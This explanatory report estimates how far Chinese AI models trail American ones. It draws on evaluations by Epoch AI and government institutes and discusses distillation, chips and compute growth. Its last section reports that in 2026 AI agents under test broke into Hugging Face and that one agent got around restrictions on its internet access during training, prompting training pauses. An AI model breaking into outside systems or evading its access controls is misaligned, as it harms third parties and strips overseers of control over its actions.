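Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, since January 2026. Its direct comparison of the two countries shows a longer lag, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind since 2023 and a range of four to 14 months.

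A model's lag is the number of months since a leading model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind. But Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag could be more than eight months or almost zero. The low end is below the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025, and the high end is just below the 159.4 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored in April 2026.

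Government tests don't rely on developers' own results. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, matched the best American models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched one almost seven months older. The institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025.

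The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests a wider range of abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capability.

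| Evaluator | Abilities | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in what models can do. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

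Percentage gaps are less useful than either measure. The state-run newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%. Stanford's AI Index gave a similar figure, 2.7%, for March 2026, based on scores of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one in Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing those preferences.

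### Why the gap is not larger

The slope of about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in training compute implies that a 16-fold advantage should bring a lead of roughly 18 points. The best American score rose by about 15 points a year between early 2025 and spring 2026, so that lead would equal about 14 months of progress. The Institute for Progress puts it at 13 months, according to Heffernan. The measured gap is only 8 points, which leaves 10 points unexplained, about as much as a 4.6-fold increase in compute would bring. If the compute ratio is really six, only about 4 points are unexplained.

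Chinese developers may be using better methods. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has published several successful ones. Its prices are also low. UK AISI calculates that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although prices also reflect profit margins. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that companies with less compute find new methods faster. American developers can test more ideas, they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and they can use whatever Chinese companies publish.

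Developers who copy American methods avoid the work of discovering them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative. But copying takes time. Even if a developer understood a new method on the day a rival released it, a three-month training run would put the developer three months behind.

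A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice usually called distillation. Epoch AI examined versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a difficult science test, compared with 72% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 34%. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of several, but less than ten. That could explain most of the unexplained 4.6-fold difference, though the evidence comes from a handful of tests.

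US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only reason for their progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, instead of six to seven, if it could not follow closely. That estimate includes the effects of leaked ideas and copied training tasks as well as distillation. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress credits distillation alone with closing about half of the expected US lead. If the institute calculated that share by subtracting the actual lag from the expected one, the share also includes everything else that narrowed the gap.

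The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. American companies block many dangerous cyber requests in their public models, so a developer that trains on those models' answers has fewer good examples to learn from. Writing exploits may also be hard for a model trained with less compute.

Any rented or smuggled chips would make the compute gap smaller than it appears. A count of chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies use abroad. Doubling the compute available to Chinese developers would account for 4.5 of the missing 10 points. American critics accuse Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand, an accusation the Chinese embassy calls entirely unfounded. Nobody outside the companies knows how much foreign compute they use, so it is difficult to separate the effect of extra compute from that of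 better methods.

Finally, the tests may understate the gap. CAISI gave the same models well-known public tests and PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public programming tasks | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
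| PortBench, private programming tasks | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can train for public tests, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web, and scores above 90% leave little room for a better model to score higher. But PortBench is only one test, and outsiders can't check it.

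The Chinese models are still useful. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1, can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Distillation, foreign chips and tests that overstate the models' ability probably all help keep the measured gap small, and the first two depend on continued access to American technology. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightened export controls and tried to stop distillation.

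### Training on Huawei's chips

Training on domestic chips would make China less dependent on that access, and Huawei has shown that large runs on them are possible. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, half as much as GPT-4 and more than twice as much as DeepSeek-R1. In Huawei's own tests the model performed close to R1, so the run showed that the chips worked, but not that Huawei used them efficiently. For a second model, which activates only some of its 718 billion parameters for each token, Huawei reported chip utilisation of 30% on about 6,000 Ascends.

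Other developers have found the chips harder to use. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascends, with encouragement from officials, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascends for serving users. The report relied on unnamed people, but one would expect training to be harder than serving. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 has four or five failures a day, and any of them can interrupt a training run. When a chip that serves users fails, the operator can send its requests to another.

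Z.ai reported in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei's hardware. An image generator needs far less compute than a leading language model, so this is weaker evidence than Pangu. China can train large models on its own chips, but no public evidence shows that any of its best models was trained only on Ascend chips.

### Models trained with public money

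A few governments have paid for models directly, and some of the developers have published enough to calculate the training compute. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon. K-EXAONE is LG's entry in a South Korean programme that supports competing teams with chips and data.

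| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | A model to compare it with | Its training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| K-EXAONE | Around the start of 2026 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Falcon 180B was among the best open models when it was released, but it used 4.5 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 for a modest improvement and was still well behind GPT-4. The institute's later Falcon models have been much smaller.

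Apertus used 50% more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is a far stronger model. Apertus's developers reported general language scores close to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released a year earlier. Their goals also differed from DeepSeek's. They published their data and code, excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, and covered more than 1,000 languages. DeepSeek put much more work into the later stages of training, which improve reasoning and programming most. Apertus is good evidence that a public supercomputer can produce a competent model, and that this much compute is not enough to make it a leading one.

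South Korea's programme aims to produce models that reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. K-EXAONE ranked seventh among open models in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with about a quarter of Kimi K2.5's compute. The government reviews the teams regularly and drops some of them. At the first review, in January 2026, it eliminated two of the five, including Naver, which had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen. These reviews let the government stop funding weak projects, but the programme's independence rule also prevents teams from using foreign components to improve their models at lower cost.

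None of these comparisons isolates the effect of state direction. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba make most of China's leading models, often with Nvidia chips that they bought or rented themselves. China also differs from the United States in export controls, wages and access to rivals' models. The public models differ from private ones in their goals as well as their funding. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers mistake China's resources for useful capabilities. Crediting China's good models to the state's data centres would be the opposite mistake. A fair test would need randomly assigned compute, as in the experiment Ho and Whitfill suggest.

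### Measuring algorithmic progress

How much a country can achieve with few chips depends on how quickly methods improve and who benefits. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much less compute newer models need to match the performance of older ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute required halved about every eight months for models released between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

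Choosing different models can change the result even more, as a calculation from Epoch AI's figures shows.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20.5 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, older methods would have needed about 23 times GPT-4's compute to reach that score, so methods became about 116 times as compute-efficient, a nearly sixfold improvement per year. Grok 4 scored 21.5 points higher than GPT-4 but used 24 times the compute. By the same calculation, compute efficiency improved by only 13% in more than two years.

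Neither answer is a good estimate of progress in general. DeepSeek may have learned from stronger models whose compute does not appear in its total, and xAI probably used its chips inefficiently. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are also speculative. Estimates will be high if they are based on the most efficient models and low if they are based on the largest. Most of these studies also count better training data as algorithmic progress, even if a company paid experts to write it.

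A second approach is to train the same small model with and without an innovation. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to check an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested produced less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

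Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes using the LSTM design and the transformer, which replaced it and is now used in nearly all language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When the researchers extrapolated that advantage to much larger models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

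Suppose a new method doubles training efficiency at 10^18 FLOP, and its advantage doubles again with each tenfold increase in compute. The method would make training 128 times as efficient at 10^24 FLOP and 256 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would get half the benefit from the same published method.

This strengthens the case for relieving a severe compute shortage, since new chips would also let researchers benefit from methods they already know. But the result rests largely on one design change, which everyone has now adopted. Many of the other innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested helped small and large models about equally. DeepSeek and Moonshot also succeeded with runs of around 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that developers can use the important recent methods well below the largest scale.

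### How developers divide their compute

The training run that produces a finished model uses a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. About a tenth of the research compute went to final training runs, so those runs took roughly 7% of the total and experiments about 64%.

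OpenAI has since expanded so much that a final training run need not occupy its chips for long. By the end of 2025 it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If it could use them all at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform as much computation as GPT-5's entire training in about 14 hours.

DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for about $6 million, which shook stock markets in January 2025, was widely misunderstood. The figure covered the rental value of the chips for the final run but not the experiments that made the run possible. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying American methods has not allowed them to skip that work. A government that buys only enough chips for one large run would leave its researchers short of compute for experiments to decide what to train.

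GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explained in 2025 that OpenAI had found a better use for extra compute in the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning. If the first stage uses 100 units of compute and the later stages use 1, a tenfold increase adds 900 units to the first stage but only 9 to the later stages. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model quickly, and a smaller model was faster to train and cheaper to serve. As the later stages grow, scaling them further takes more compute, so Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger total training runs with GPT-6.

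OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year, even though a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 could make compute look unimportant. Serving users is likely to take more of that growth because demand for tokens is rising much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of methods, and that better methods come from spending more compute on research. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Their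 model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If horizons double every seven months and compute growth (on a logarithmic scale) falls by half, the doubling time will rise to 14 months.

OpenAI projects that growth in its compute will slow towards the end of the decade. Under that projection, the model implies that AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The delay is so long because slower growth in compute also slows the search for better methods.

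As with the Soviet data, compute grew steadily along with everything else, so the trend can't show how much it contributed on its own. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI systems won't speed up research enough to make up for the missing chips. Seven years is therefore better read as the delay if research depends heavily on compute than as a central forecast.

Differences in growth rates also affect the gap between countries. China's official capacity has been growing about 1.9-fold a year, and OpenAI's about fourfold. If those rates continued and nothing else changed, the American lead would grow each year by almost 5 index points, or about four months. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may already be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less certain about the longer term, when China may make many more chips.

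Safety concerns, not a shortage of chips, held back some of the largest American AI training in 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

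The August pause was short compared with a six-month lead, and the companies could use the idle chips for other work. A longer pause might narrow China's gap by less than the length of the pause. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from. This argument would not apply to a developer that could find the next improvements on its own, which takes experiments and the chips to run them.
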